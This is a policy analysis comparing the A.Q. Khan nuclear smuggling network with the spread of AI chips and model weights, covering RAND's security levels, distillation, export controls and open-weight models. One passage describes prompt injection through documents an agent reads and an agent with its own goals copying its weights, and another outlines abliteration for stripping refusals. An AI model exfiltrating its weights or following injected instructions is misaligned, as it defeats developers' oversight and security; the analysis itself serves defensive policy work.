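Libya was the most ambitious customer. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2008), Khan first offered it centrifuges in January 1984, but Libya declined because it lacked the people to run such a programme. It later ordered 10,000 advanced centrifuges. Albright and Hinderstein estimate in *Unraveling the A. Q. Khan and Future Proliferation Networks* that the planned plant could have made enough highly enriched uranium for about ten weapons a year. Each centrifuge had roughly 100 different components, so the network had to supply about a million parts.

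### How the goods moved

The network divided this order among at least half a dozen workshops, so that most suppliers saw only a small part of it. The IAEA lists companies or other entities in 13 countries. Workshops in Turkey assembled motors and power supplies, and a South African company built the equipment that feeds gas into the centrifuges and removes it.

A Malaysian company, Scomi Precision Engineering (SCOPE), made about 15 per cent of the components. Tahir told the company that the parts were for the oil and gas industry. SCOPE's factory, which had some 30 permanent staff, cut them from 300 tonnes of aluminium of a kind that export controls did not cover. Urs Tinner, the Swiss consultant who oversaw the work, took back the drawing for each component once the staff had finished the part, and erased the technical drawings from the factory's computer.

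The Malaysian police concluded that SCOPE's managers did not know what they were making. This is plausible, because Malaysian nuclear specialists who studied photographs of the parts could not say for certain that they came from a centrifuge. But the Taipei Times (2008) reported that the prime minister's son had a stake in SCOPE's parent company, so the police finding should be treated with some caution.

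The workshops sent their products to Dubai with false end-user certificates, the documents that state who will use the goods. Members of the network repackaged the goods there and shipped them on to Libya. Dubai's free zone made few meaningful checks on goods passing through.

Membership in the Nuclear Suppliers Group sometimes made smuggling easier. South Africa and Turkey were both members, so companies there could import sensitive goods from other members with almost no checks on what they did with them.

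Pakistani officials helped with the original purchasing, and embassies in Europe sent equipment home in diplomatic bags. The officials' role in the later sales is less clear. Corera thinks they had a good idea of the exchange with North Korea, while the sales to Libya looked more like private business. Khan first said he had acted alone, then claimed he had followed government orders. Albright and Rietz, in *Closing the Tinners’ Swiss Criminal Case*, give little credence to the second claim.

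The United States looked away for a different reason. It needed Pakistan's help against the Soviet army in Afghanistan, and American law tied aid to a yearly assurance that Pakistan had no nuclear weapon. The administration kept giving that assurance through the 1980s, even when, in Corera's view, Pakistan fairly obviously had one.

### Sixteen years of sales

Western intelligence agencies suspected by the early 1990s that Pakistan was helping Iran build centrifuges, but governments did little. By 2000 American intelligence had partly penetrated the network. Acting was still hard because Khan was a national hero in Pakistan and, after September 2001, the United States needed Pakistan again, this time against al-Qaeda. American and British officials considered blowing up factories in Malaysia but decided against it.

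In February 2003 IAEA inspectors visited Natanz, a secret enrichment site in Iran. When one of them asked how Iran had advanced so quickly, his escort said it had used information from the internet. Another inspector, Trevor Edwards, had worked at Urenco in the 1970s and recognised the company's design down to the millimetre.

On 4 October 2003 the authorities searched the *BBC China*, a German-owned ship, in the Italian port of Taranto and seized five containers of SCOPE's parts on their way to Libya. They missed the centrifuge parts from Turkey that were also aboard, and those parts went on to Libya. Tahir claimed that he sent another shipment of electrical equipment there two weeks later without any trouble.

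Libya, which was already negotiating in secret with the United States and Britain, announced in December that it was giving up its weapons programme. Its disclosures exposed much of the network, 16 years after the first sale to Iran. Pakistan arrested Khan early the next year.

### Who paid for it

Albright and Rietz describe what happened to the main figures:

| Person | Part in the network | Outcome |
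|---|---|---|
| A.Q. Khan | Leader | Confession, pardon and several years of house arrest |
| B.S.A. Tahir | Organised production and payments | Four years in detention in Malaysia without charge |
| Gotthard Lerch | Equipment for the Libyan plant | Sentence of five and a half years, of which he served two |
| Gerhard Wisser and Daniel Geiges | Worked with Lerch in South Africa | Sentences of up to 18 years, but in practice five years, mostly of house arrest |
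| Urs Tinner | Oversaw production at SCOPE | 4.2 years, all served before the verdict |
| Marco Tinner | Kept the family company's accounts | 2.4 years, all served before the verdict |
| Friedrich Tinner | The brothers' father, a supplier since the 1970s | Two years of probation, after five months in custody |

By one estimate, the network had more than 50 important members, many of whom never faced charges. Judges in the Swiss case presented evidence that the Tinner family had received 25.6 million Swiss francs, 22.5 million of it from Tahir. The CIA had also paid the family at least $1 million for working against the network, and the Bush administration pressed Switzerland to treat them leniently.

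Prosecutors had other difficulties. Fitzpatrick (2007) told Congress in *Nuclear Black Markets* that evidence from spies often fails to meet the standards of a court, and that the network broke no law in some of the countries it used. Where there was a law, prosecutors still had to prove that a supplier knew what the parts were for. The Swiss court itself thought the penalties too low, and nobody went back to prison, so it is hard to accept Albright and Rietz's view that the verdict is a strong deterrent.

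### Are chips like centrifuge parts?

Centrifuge equipment was bulky. Police who raided the South African factory found a two-storey steel system for 1,000 centrifuges, packed into 11 freight containers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *New Branch Found in Nuclear Network*. Thousands of AI servers would also fill many containers, and the Megaspeed and Operation Gatekeeper cases suggest that they too pass through brokers and countries with busy ports.

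AI chips should be easier to control at the factory than centrifuge parts. Khan's network could get an ordinary workshop to make centrifuge parts from uncontrolled aluminium, but no ordinary workshop can make an H100. A register that begins at the factory could therefore cover nearly all the chips a smuggler might obtain. Chips are also easier to identify than SCOPE's parts were.

Seizing shipments, on the other hand, does less damage to a chip smuggler. A centrifuge is useless until the buyer has all the essential parts. Libya received large quantities of components for its advanced centrifuges but none of the parts that rotate, so it could not complete the machines it had ordered. Suppose a centrifuge has 100 essential parts, and the authorities have a 5 per cent chance of cutting off the supply of each. The chance that the buyer gets them all is

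0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.006, or about 0.6 per cent.

If the authorities instead seize 5 per cent of a smuggler's chips, the other 95 per cent still work. This comparison exaggerates how much a seizure hurts a centrifuge buyer, because he can reorder and many parts are easy to replace. Even so, it explains why an occasional seizure could delay Libya but would barely affect someone who needs only 16 chips.

Alfred Hempel, a German dealer who supplied India in Khan's time, often sent heavy water in loads of just under 1,000 kg, the amount at which he would have had to notify the authorities. The American rule of November 2026 gives renters of computing power a similar reason to stay just below its limit of about 750 H100s. Iraq secretly bought half of a German engineering company in 1987, and a similar hidden stake could get around the rule's checks on who owns a customer.

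Exemptions for trusted companies, which Hendrycks and colleagues propose and the November rule includes, carry a related risk. Khan's suppliers benefited from being in trusted countries, and a chip smuggler would have good reason to look for a partner inside a trusted company. The Supermicro case, for example, involves employees of an American company.

How well governments enforce chip controls will also depend on their other priorities. American officials knew a lot about Khan for years but repeatedly put a war or an alliance first. Serial numbers and location checks would give officials better evidence than the paperwork of the 1990s, but they would still have to act on it against a country whose help the United States may need. Fitzpatrick adds that export controls are only as good as their weakest link, and in Khan's case the weak links included countries with no suitable law.

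### Are weights like the drawings?

Albright and Hinderstein call the network's library of centrifuge drawings and manuals the key to its success. Corera reports that members began copying the designs onto CDs in Dubai in 2002. The IAEA found that much of the network's sensitive information, including some on weapon design, was in electronic form, which made it easier to use and pass on.

Libya had bought drawings of a 1960s Chinese warhead. Swiss investigators found designs for smaller, more advanced warheads on the Tinners' encrypted computers, as Albright (2008) reports in *Swiss Smugglers Had Advanced Nuclear Weapons Designs*. One of these designs was reportedly also on computers in Bangkok and several other cities, according to the Arms Control Association's *Swiss Destroy Key A.Q. Khan Evidence*. A senior IAEA official quoted by Albright wondered how anyone could recover the designs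 without knowing who had them.

The Swiss government tried to destroy its collection of the Tinners' files, about 500 gigabytes on more than 80 drives. An AI model with one trillion weights takes up roughly the same space at 4 bits per weight. Copies of the files kept turning up in archives that officials had overlooked, and Switzerland had already shared evidence with other governments and the IAEA. Any copies that the smugglers had hidden elsewhere were beyond the government's reach, as copies of a leaked AI model would be.

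Even so, the comparison understates the problem with weights. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) likens chips to centrifuges, because a data centre uses many chips to train a model just as a plant uses many centrifuges to enrich uranium. By that analogy, a model's weights correspond to the enriched uranium. A buyer of centrifuge drawings is spared years of research but still has to build and run the plant, while a buyer of weights is spared the whole cost of training and can copy them for the next buyer.

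Khan's customers needed years to use what they bought. Iran acquired its first designs in 1987 and was still building its enrichment plant when inspectors arrived in 2003. Libya resumed its purchases in 1995, successfully tested a single centrifuge in 2000, and never completed a cascade, the linked group of centrifuges that does the enriching. Intelligence agencies could therefore watch the network for years and still stop Libya in time, but a stolen AI model works as soon as someone loads it onto enough chips.

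A group planning a biological attack would still need a laboratory and practical skill, so some delay would remain. AI may also shorten the delays in nuclear work. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) suggests that AI could reduce the need for tacit knowledge in designing and making nuclear weapons. If so, Khan's old drawings would be more useful today than they were to Libya.

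Libya also had warhead drawings but no highly enriched uranium to put in a warhead. A lack of chips could similarly limit the misuse of model weights. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) argues that, under an international agreement banning some kinds of AI research, anyone who wanted to automate the banned work would usually need both unmonitored chips and the weights of a capable model. Limits on chips would do little, however, to stop a group that only wants advice from a single copy of a model.

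Selling a stolen AI model would also be simpler than selling nuclear technology. Khan needed factories, shipping agents and false papers in several countries, and each additional supplier gave intelligence agencies another chance to infiltrate his network. An employee who stole a model might need only a storage device and one buyer.

Finally, all of Khan's known customers were states. Albright and Hinderstein mentioned suspicions in 2005 that members of the network had helped al-Qaeda, but Corera said the following year that there was no evidence of any sale or contact. Other Pakistani nuclear scientists did meet Osama bin Laden shortly before the attacks of September 2001. A group in hiding had no use for 10,000 centrifuges and could not have paid for them, but it could use an AI model that fits on two servers. The absence of terrorists among Khan's known customers therefore does not show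 that traffickers would refuse to deal with them.

Libya also wanted better relations with the United States and Britain, and it gave investigators much of what they know about the network. A terrorist cell that had bought a stolen model would have little reason to name its supplier.

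## Can model weights be kept from thieves and leakers?

Anyone who copies an AI model's weights gets the result of its training without paying for that training. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. To use a stolen copy, a thief needs only enough chips to run it and knowledge of the model's architecture, the arrangement of calculations that use the weights. An engineer could memorise the architecture, and a thief might be able to work it out from the weights. RAND puts the cost of running a model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (words or parts of words).

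Theft of model weights is hard to notice and impossible to undo. A thief can copy the weights and leave the original in place, so nothing goes missing as it would if plutonium were stolen. Police may recover stolen plutonium, but with weights, as with the Tinners' files, nobody can be sure of having seized every copy. Hendrycks and colleagues describe such information as "irreversibly proliferated". RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked permanently. The models came from Meta and the French company Mistral. Those leaks matter little today because much stronger models are free to download, but neither company could have reversed them.

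### Intruders, insiders, suppliers and agents

RAND lists 38 ways to steal weights. Attackers have used most of them against real systems, though not necessarily those of AI developers. An outsider might exploit a software flaw or trick an employee into revealing a password. The easiest target may be a copy that someone made for an experiment and forgot to protect. In September 2026, Google's Threat Intelligence Group warned that hackers were increasingly going after proprietary AI models and source code, according to CNN's *US claims Chinese AI firms are carrying out ‘industrial-scale’ theft*.

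The experts RAND interviewed disagreed about many threats but generally agreed that insiders, who do not have to break in, are a serious one. An employee who takes a bribe will probably deliver the weights to one buyer, who has a reason to keep them private. An employee who believes that AI should belong to everyone may publish them, which is worse for nonproliferation because terrorists can then download them too. Hendrycks and colleagues worry about beliefs of this kind, and quote the AI textbook author Rich Sutton as saying that "succession to AI is inevitable". But a person can hold that view without being willing to steal a model, and a company that screened its staff for opinions would turn away many harmless people.

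Coercion can turn a loyal employee into a thief. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine a researcher at an American company who visits a rival country, where officials will not let her leave until she tells them about confidential work. Checks on her finances or politics would have revealed nothing. A better protection is to ensure that no employee can copy the weights alone, so that threatening one person is not enough.

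Hendrycks and colleagues also want governments to relax the anti-discrimination rules that limit background checks, and to tell developers about people other AI companies have fired as security risks. This could stop a known thief from getting a job at another company. It could also end the career of someone a manager wrongly suspected, and Chinese researchers would probably face the most suspicion.

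A supplier may have access that the developer never meant to give. Developers rely on other companies for servers, software, maintenance and often the data centre itself, and an attacker who compromises one of these companies may reach the weights through it. RAND's advice for the middle levels of its security scale covers even the air conditioners. Some customers also run a developer's model on their own premises, so the weights are also stored in buildings where the developer has less control over security.

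AI agents working inside a company could also become a route for weights to get out. RAND's 2024 report includes attacks in which text sent to a model causes the surrounding software to run the attacker's code. An agent that writes software and runs experiments may hold the same passwords as an engineer, and an attacker could exploit that access by hiding instructions in a document the agent will read. An agent with goals of its own might also copy its weights without an outside attacker. Interviews and the threat of prison don't work on an agent, but restricted permissions, activity logs and limits on outgoing data work much as they do for people. RAND's experts said they were very unsure how feasible AI-specific attacks were.

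### RAND's five levels

RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts, including six national security officials and 14 senior staff at leading AI companies. To define the levels of RAND's security scale, the researchers sorted attacks into five classes by the money and skill behind them, estimated which methods each class could use, and listed the measures needed to stop them. Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it.

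| Level | Whom it should probably stop | Typical measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Multifactor login, regular software updates, basic staff training |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers; guarded data centres; security reviews by outsiders |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, well-resourced terrorists, disgruntled employees | Very few people with access; software that lets staff use the weights without copying them; approval by more than one person |
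| SL4 | Most standard operations by the leading state hackers | Isolated storage; limits on outgoing data built into hardware; no personal devices near the machines |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Fully isolated networks for training and research; special hardware that runs the model but never reveals its weights |

The levels are based on the judgement of experts, who agreed more about weak attackers than about strong ones. RAND says the levels are neither a complete standard nor a set of compliance rules. A system at a given level should "likely" defeat the attacker in question, but a lucky or persistent one could still succeed.

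The largest change for nonproliferation comes between SL2 and SL3. A company at SL2 does what a well-run technology firm should do, but RAND's measures for that level do not address insiders at all. Several early steps that Hendrycks and colleagues recommend, such as multifactor login and automatic screen locks, belong to SL1. They also recommend limiting access to people who need it and layering defences. Layering comes closer to SL3, which requires two independent layers of security.

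Their most unusual suggestion is that developers publicly claim to have hidden backdoors in their weights, whether or not this is true. A foreign army might hesitate to rely on a stolen model that could contain a backdoor. A terrorist who wants advice for a few weeks has much less to fear. A real backdoor would also endanger the developer's own customers if somebody else found it.

### Slowing the file down

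Weights are much bigger than most secrets, and defenders can exploit this. The trillion-weight model in the earlier example takes up 1 terabyte, or 8 × 10¹² bits. The time needed to send it out depends on the speed of the connection:

at 1 gigabit a second, 8 × 10¹² ÷ 10⁹ = 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours;

at 1 megabit a second, 8 × 10¹² ÷ 10⁶ = 8,000,000 seconds, or about 93 days.

An intruder could finish the faster transfer overnight. The slower one gives the defenders 93 days to notice. If they have a 5 per cent chance of noticing each day, independently of other days, the thief's chance of finishing undetected is 0.95⁹³, or less than 1 per cent.

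Such a limit is practical because a chatbot's answers contain little data. Suppose a model writes 100 tokens a second for each user and each token takes four bytes. One conversation then needs 3,200 bits a second, so a connection of 1 megabit a second can carry about 300 conversations at once. The machines can still exchange data at full speed, since the limit applies only where data leaves the protected area.

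A popular service is harder to protect. A million simultaneous conversations would produce 3.2 gigabits of data a second, enough to hide a transfer of the whole model in about 42 minutes. The developer therefore has to limit outgoing data separately for each small group of machines, and watch for a thief who takes a piece of the model from every group. Video services need far more bandwidth than text services. A thief can also shrink the file. Storing each weight in 4 bits would cut the transfer time from 93 days to about 46.

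At SL4, RAND places the network limit in hardware because an intruder who controls the software could raise a software limit. A network limit can't stop someone from walking out with a storage drive, and a one-terabyte drive fits in a pocket. For this reason, RAND also calls for a ban on personal devices near the machines and a record of everyone who enters at SL4.

### Where developers stand

Outsiders know little about how well the leading developers meet these standards. A speaker in *Security*, an undated talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, said that the companies do not publicly state their levels, so people had to rely on estimates. She also said that developers sometimes still kept weights on researchers' own machines, including laptops, though she expected this to become less common. A company that does this does not meet SL2.

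Anthropic has published more about its security than most AI companies. In May 2025 it announced stricter security for its new model, Claude Opus 4. The more than 100 measures included limits on outgoing data and a requirement that two people approve access to the weights. Anthropic intended them to stop sophisticated non-state attackers, but not states or the most sophisticated insiders. That is roughly SL3 without part of its protection against insiders. This information comes from the company itself and is more than a year old.

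There appears to be no public, independent audit that rates a leading developer on RAND's scale. Companies have a fair reason to keep the details secret, since a list of weaknesses would help attackers. But an inspector could publish the level without the details, as auditors do with banks' accounts. Without a published rating, a government that relies on developers to keep weights from terrorists has to trust what they say about their own security.

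### Is SL3 or SL4 enough?

Hendrycks and colleagues want security that defeats well-resourced terrorists and ideological insiders, which is almost exactly how RAND describes SL3. But they also count pariah states as rogue actors. RAND cites an estimate that North Korea spends between $400 million and $800 million a year on cyber operations, and RAND designed SL4 to stop leading state-sponsored groups. If the proposal is meant to stop North Korea from stealing model weights, SL3 is too low.

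They reject SL5 because Hendrycks thinks it would require dismissals, clearances and relocation. They write that Chinese nationals make up a double-digit percentage of researchers at most American AI companies, and that dismissing them would drive their talent abroad.

These drawbacks depend on what the company is trying to protect. Most researchers do not need to copy or read the weights, and RAND thinks most uses can go through an interface that prevents copying. A company could therefore restrict the weights to a handful of vetted people and still employ everyone else. In a later report, RAND calls the techniques behind AI progress far harder to contain than weights, because they are spread across code, documents, conversations and people's memories. The objection about talent is therefore strong against a plan to keep research ideas from China, but weaker if the plan is only to protect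 the weights. Some inconvenience would remain, since researchers who change and test models all day would have to do it through restricted software.

People who favour SL5 also dispute how much it must reduce productivity. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, whose first revision appeared in May 2026, aims to set requirements for data centres that protect weights at this level and still let developers work efficiently. It describes SL5 only as security that "could plausibly thwart" the most capable states. RAND argued in 2024 that spending on security had to start at once, because AI might improve faster than companies could build strong defences.

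For preventing terrorism, the value of SL5 depends mainly on how careless a state thief would be. Suppose that a great power has a 50 per cent chance of stealing a model under SL4 and a 10 per cent chance under SL5, and that it then has a 5 per cent chance of letting a copy reach terrorists. The risk from this route is

0.5 × 0.05 = 2.5 per cent under SL4, and 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.5 per cent under SL5.

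SL5 removes two percentage points of risk in this example, which would matter a great deal for a model that could help cause a pandemic. If the thief guards its copy so well that the chance of a leak is only 0.5 per cent, SL5 removes 0.2 points, and the money might do more good elsewhere. Nobody outside the intelligence services has much evidence about the right figures. Hendrycks and colleagues reasonably assume that theft by a superpower is far less dangerous than publication, but such a theft can lead to publication.

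SL4 looks like the better minimum for models that could help with mass killing. It addresses the threat from North Korea, and its main measures protect the machines without requiring the company to dismiss its foreign staff. The case for going on to SL5 is stronger for anyone who also wants to keep American models from China. That goal has more to do with competition between states than with nonproliferation as Hendrycks and colleagues define it.

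### Copying a model through its answers

Even perfect protection of the weights would not stop distillation, in which a developer trains one model on another's outputs. Financial Express' *What is AI distillation* calls the stronger model the teacher and the other the student. The student's developer sends the teacher many questions and adjusts the student's weights until it gives similar answers. The student acquires some of the teacher's abilities without its developer ever seeing the teacher's weights. Companies often use distillation legitimately to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models.

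On 8 September 2026 the FBI, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. MeriTalk lists the companies as DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies said the companies had extracted billions of tokens since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness", according to AP's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026). CNN reports that the companies allegedly used a grey market of intermediaries, known as transfer stations, to get around the American companies' restrictions.

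In April, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios had already accused mostly China-based groups of using proxy accounts and jailbreaks (inputs that get past a model's safeguards) to extract American models' abilities, as Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports. After the September advisory, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions.

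China's Commerce Ministry called the claims groundless and promised countermeasures if the United States acted on them. In *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, an article in the state-run Global Times, Chen and Li (2026) report the ministry's argument that developers everywhere, including American ones, use distillation, and that calling it an attack is a double standard. The foreign ministry credited China's progress to the country's own scientific strength. Showing that distillation is normal would not settle whether the accused companies did it. Outsiders also cannot check much of the American evidence, which is in the records of companies that compete with the accused.

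Anthropic gave the most specific figures, claiming that three Chinese companies had conducted more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy customer might easily reach, so a limit on each account would have caught little. The limits on outgoing data that protect weights would not have helped either. If each answer averaged 1,000 tokens of four bytes, all the answers would total 64 gigabytes, which a connection of 1 megabit a second could deliver in six days.

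A terrorist group is unlikely to distil a leading model itself, because it would need an already capable student model, chips to train it and people who know how. The danger is that a company does the work and then publishes the student's weights. The student may lack the teacher's refusals, because its developer chooses what to train it on. But a teacher that refuses dangerous questions gives the student no answers to them, so good safeguards on the original model also limit what a distiller can take. That is presumably why the White House complained about jailbreaks as well as fake accounts.

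### The control on exporting weights

For a short time the United States also treated weights as a controlled export. In the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, BIS created a category, ECCN 4E091, for the weights of closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework for AI*, a summary from the law firm Wiley, explains that exporters would have needed a licence for every destination unless an exception applied. BIS would normally have refused a licence, except for close partners such as Japan, Germany and Taiwan.

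These would have been the first US export controls on model weights, according to Mondaq's *Trump Administration Charts New Path On AI Export Controls*. The Trump administration dropped the rule two days before companies had to comply, arguing that it would stifle innovation and damage relations with other countries. The formal repeal in November 2026 removed ECCN 4E091 and a companion rule on weights produced abroad using American technology, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). There is therefore no record of how well the control works in practice.

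The former export control on model weights could not have stopped thieves, because they do not apply for licences. It did not cover open-weight models, and it would not have covered a distilled student model trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. It would have been useful for governing honest companies that wanted to place copies of their models in foreign data centres, where each additional copy must be guarded. In Malaysia, for example, the chips in a data centre may now need an American licence, but the closed model that runs on them no longer falls under any export control written for weights.

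## What happens when a capable model's weights are published?

Anyone can download a published model, whereas a stolen one may stay with the thief. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) points out in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that developers who publish a model permanently lose the ability to monitor its use, close accounts and apply later fixes, as they could with a closed model. Moonshot AI published Kimi K3 under a custom licence, according to TechInformed, but a licence only deters people who are afraid of being sued.

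Users can remove a published model's refusals with further training or with abliteration, a method that requires no training. In abliteration, the user gives the model some questions it refuses and some it answers, then compares the numbers inside the model in the two cases. The average difference is a pattern associated with refusing. The user then edits the weights so the model can no longer produce that pattern, and it mostly stops refusing.

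### A red line for AI virologists

Hendrycks and colleagues want an international agreement against publishing the weights of any AI that matches an expert virologist. Developers could still build such a model and sell access to it under safeguards. They cite as a precedent the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, which bans germ weapons. They argue that states have a common interest in such a ban because germs multiply and nobody can control where they spread.

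Governments would first have to agree on what "expert-level" means. If it means matching experts' exam scores, open-weight models may already qualify. OpenAI's o3 outscored most expert virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test in 2025. On Epoch AI's general index of AI capability, o3 scores 147.3, while two open-weight models from April 2026, GLM-5.1 and Kimi K2.6, score 149.9 and 151.6. The index does not measure virology, so either model might still do worse than o3 on the virology test. If "expert-level" instead means that a model helps novices succeed in a laboratory, even o3 might fall short, since the 2025 trial found no clear benefit. Such trials also take months, and a developer eager to publish would not want to wait.

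Government testers can work quickly. A former American diplomat writes in Just Security that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release, but that the results went unpublished for months because the Commerce Department's leaders could not decide what to do. CAISI and its British counterpart, AISI, published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) a week after Moonshot launched the model and four days before it was due to publish the weights. That left a little time to object, but neither institute had any authority over Moonshot, a Chinese company. The United States and nine other governments share testing methods, but China, whose companies publish the strongest open-weight models, is not among them.

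Violations would be easier to detect than under the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors and did not stop the Soviet Union from making anthrax in secret, because publishing is a public act. But detection would come too late, because people start copying the files as soon as they appear. Hosting websites could slow a model's spread by deleting it, but they could not recall copies already made. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, likewise argues that controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints. The most useful one is the developer's own government, which can threaten penalties before publication.

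Every government with a capable developer would therefore have to take part. If ten developers could each build such a model, and each had an independent 95 per cent chance of keeping to the agreement, the chance that all ten would keep to it would be about 60 per cent (0.95¹⁰).

### How far behind are open-weight models?

If a company keeps its weights private but somebody else later publishes an equally capable model, the company has only delayed the spread of that ability. Researchers estimate the delay by working out how long ago the best closed models performed as well as the best open-weight models do now.

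In May 2026, Epoch AI put the average lag since January at four months, or 8 points on its index, which combines the results of many tests. Eight points is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's previous estimate, in October 2025, was three months and 7 points. The change may mean little, because the scores are imprecise. Kimi K2.6's score, for example, has an uncertainty range of 148.4 to 159.3, which is wider than the 8-point gap.

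AISI's July 2026 estimate of four to seven months covers only hacking. Its testers gave the models 70 short tasks and also ran them on cyber ranges. Some of the tasks were suitable for a data analyst with little knowledge of security, while others usually require ten years' experience. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai published in June 2026, matched the best closed models from four months earlier on the short tasks. On the main range it got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older.

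DeepSeek V4-Pro was five months behind on the short tasks. On the range, it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the best closed models at hacking, so the headline figure understates V4-Pro's lag on the range. AISI gives the ranges less weight because it has only a few of them. In AISI's unpublished tests of models from most of 2025, open models lagged by six to ten months.

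AISI also warns that open-weight models may not keep pace with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, two closed models that brought unusually large gains in hacking in April 2026. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimated that Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind on a separate index of hacking ability.

| Estimate | What it covers | Open-weight models | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
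| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability across many tests | The best since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| AISI, July 2026 | 70 short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 and 5 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Long attacks on practice networks | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Combined hacking tests | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

The estimates come from different tests, so the table does not show a trend.

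Public tests may also overstate a model's ability if its developer trained it on similar questions. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on standard coding tests. But CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on a coding test that CAISI had written and kept private.

For a terrorist group, the size of the model matters as well as its score. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics chip matched the leading models from a year or less earlier. If that continues, a group willing to wait a year would not even need the two servers from the earlier example.

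### What tests of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 found

CAISI tested GLM-5.2 on 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from web pages. The model had to turn each flaw into the most powerful attack it could. GLM-5.2 scored 21 per cent, against 57 per cent for Mythos Preview. In the later joint test, Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent but never became able to run arbitrary code on the target. The best closed models achieved this for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

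Kimi K3 completed all 32 steps of an attack on a practice network in one of ten attempts. UK AISI and CAISI conclude that it can attack small, weakly defended business networks by itself if someone first gets it into the network and tells it to attack.

Neither model's safeguards did much to stop this. GLM-5.2 refused most of CAISI's 30 openly malicious requests but none of ten tasks that involved building an attack without a stated malicious purpose, so an attacker could leave out the purpose. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that people on Russian-language hacking forums were already discussing how easy GLM-5.2 was to jailbreak. CAISI found it moderately resistant to publicly known jailbreaks, but the disagreement hardly matters because anyone who runs the model can remove its refusals.

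Open-weight models also make failed attempts cheaper. AISI calculated that a full-length run on its practice network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. V4-Pro does not get as far, but an attacker could run it 70 times for the price of one run with Opus.

There is much less public evidence about biology. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions more often and in more detail than American models did, though less often than other Chinese models. It did not check whether the answers were right. GLM-5.2 also scored 91 per cent on a set of graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics, about the same as Claude Opus 4.8. Neither result shows whether the model could guide someone through making a virus, which is the ability that the proposed red line concerns. The joint assessment of Kimi K3 did not cover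 biology.

### Making publication safer

A developer can try to make a model safe to publish by leaving dangerous material out of its training data. The model then never acquires the knowledge that refusal training would only hide. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this by filtering out text related to biological threats and training models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch. They then tried to restore the knowledge by training the models on up to 300 million tokens of such text. The filtered models resisted this far longer than models with other protections, and they were not measurably worse at unrelated tasks.

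But the filtered models could still use dangerous information if someone supplied it in a question or through a search tool. They were also less than a hundredth the size of a model with one trillion weights, and a larger model might work out some of what the filter had removed. Hacking knowledge is likely to be harder to filter out, because much of it is ordinary programming.

OpenAI used a different method, worst-case testing, before it published its gpt-oss models in August 2025. It trained them further to make them as capable as possible in biology, as an attacker might. On one set of biology questions, the normal version of the larger model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the altered version did well. But the altered version fell far short of human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. OpenAI concluded that publication might add slightly to the biological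 risk but would not greatly increase the biological capabilities already available, because on nearly every test some existing open-weight model scored close to the altered version.

Worst-case testing is much more informative than testing whether the released version refuses harmful requests. Comparing a new model with existing ones is a weaker safeguard, because each new model becomes part of the baseline for the next. Eight successive releases, each 10 per cent more dangerous than the last, would more than double the danger, although each increase would look small.

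A third approach is to delay publication while selected organisations test the model. Z.ai withheld GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while vetted security partners tested it, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. The delay gave those partners time to find and fix some flaws before attackers had the model. Two weeks is too short to protect a hospital or power company that takes months to update its software, or to prepare for a biological threat.

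The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes exempting American developers from antitrust law so that they can cooperate against security threats. In return, they would publish capable models on a predictable schedule, but only after those models had passed an independent risk evaluation. The paper concedes that the range of models both strong enough to compete with Chinese ones and safe enough to publish is narrow.

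### Do attackers or defenders gain more?

Hendrycks and colleagues would let a dual-use technology spread freely if it mainly helped defenders, and restrict it if it mainly helped attackers cause catastrophes. They would restrict AI for virology and for attacks on infrastructure. Power and water systems often cannot stop to install updates, and some rely on software whose maker has gone out of business. A flaw may therefore remain unfixed for years, and an attacker needs only one. A new pathogen can likewise spread while researchers are still looking for a treatment.

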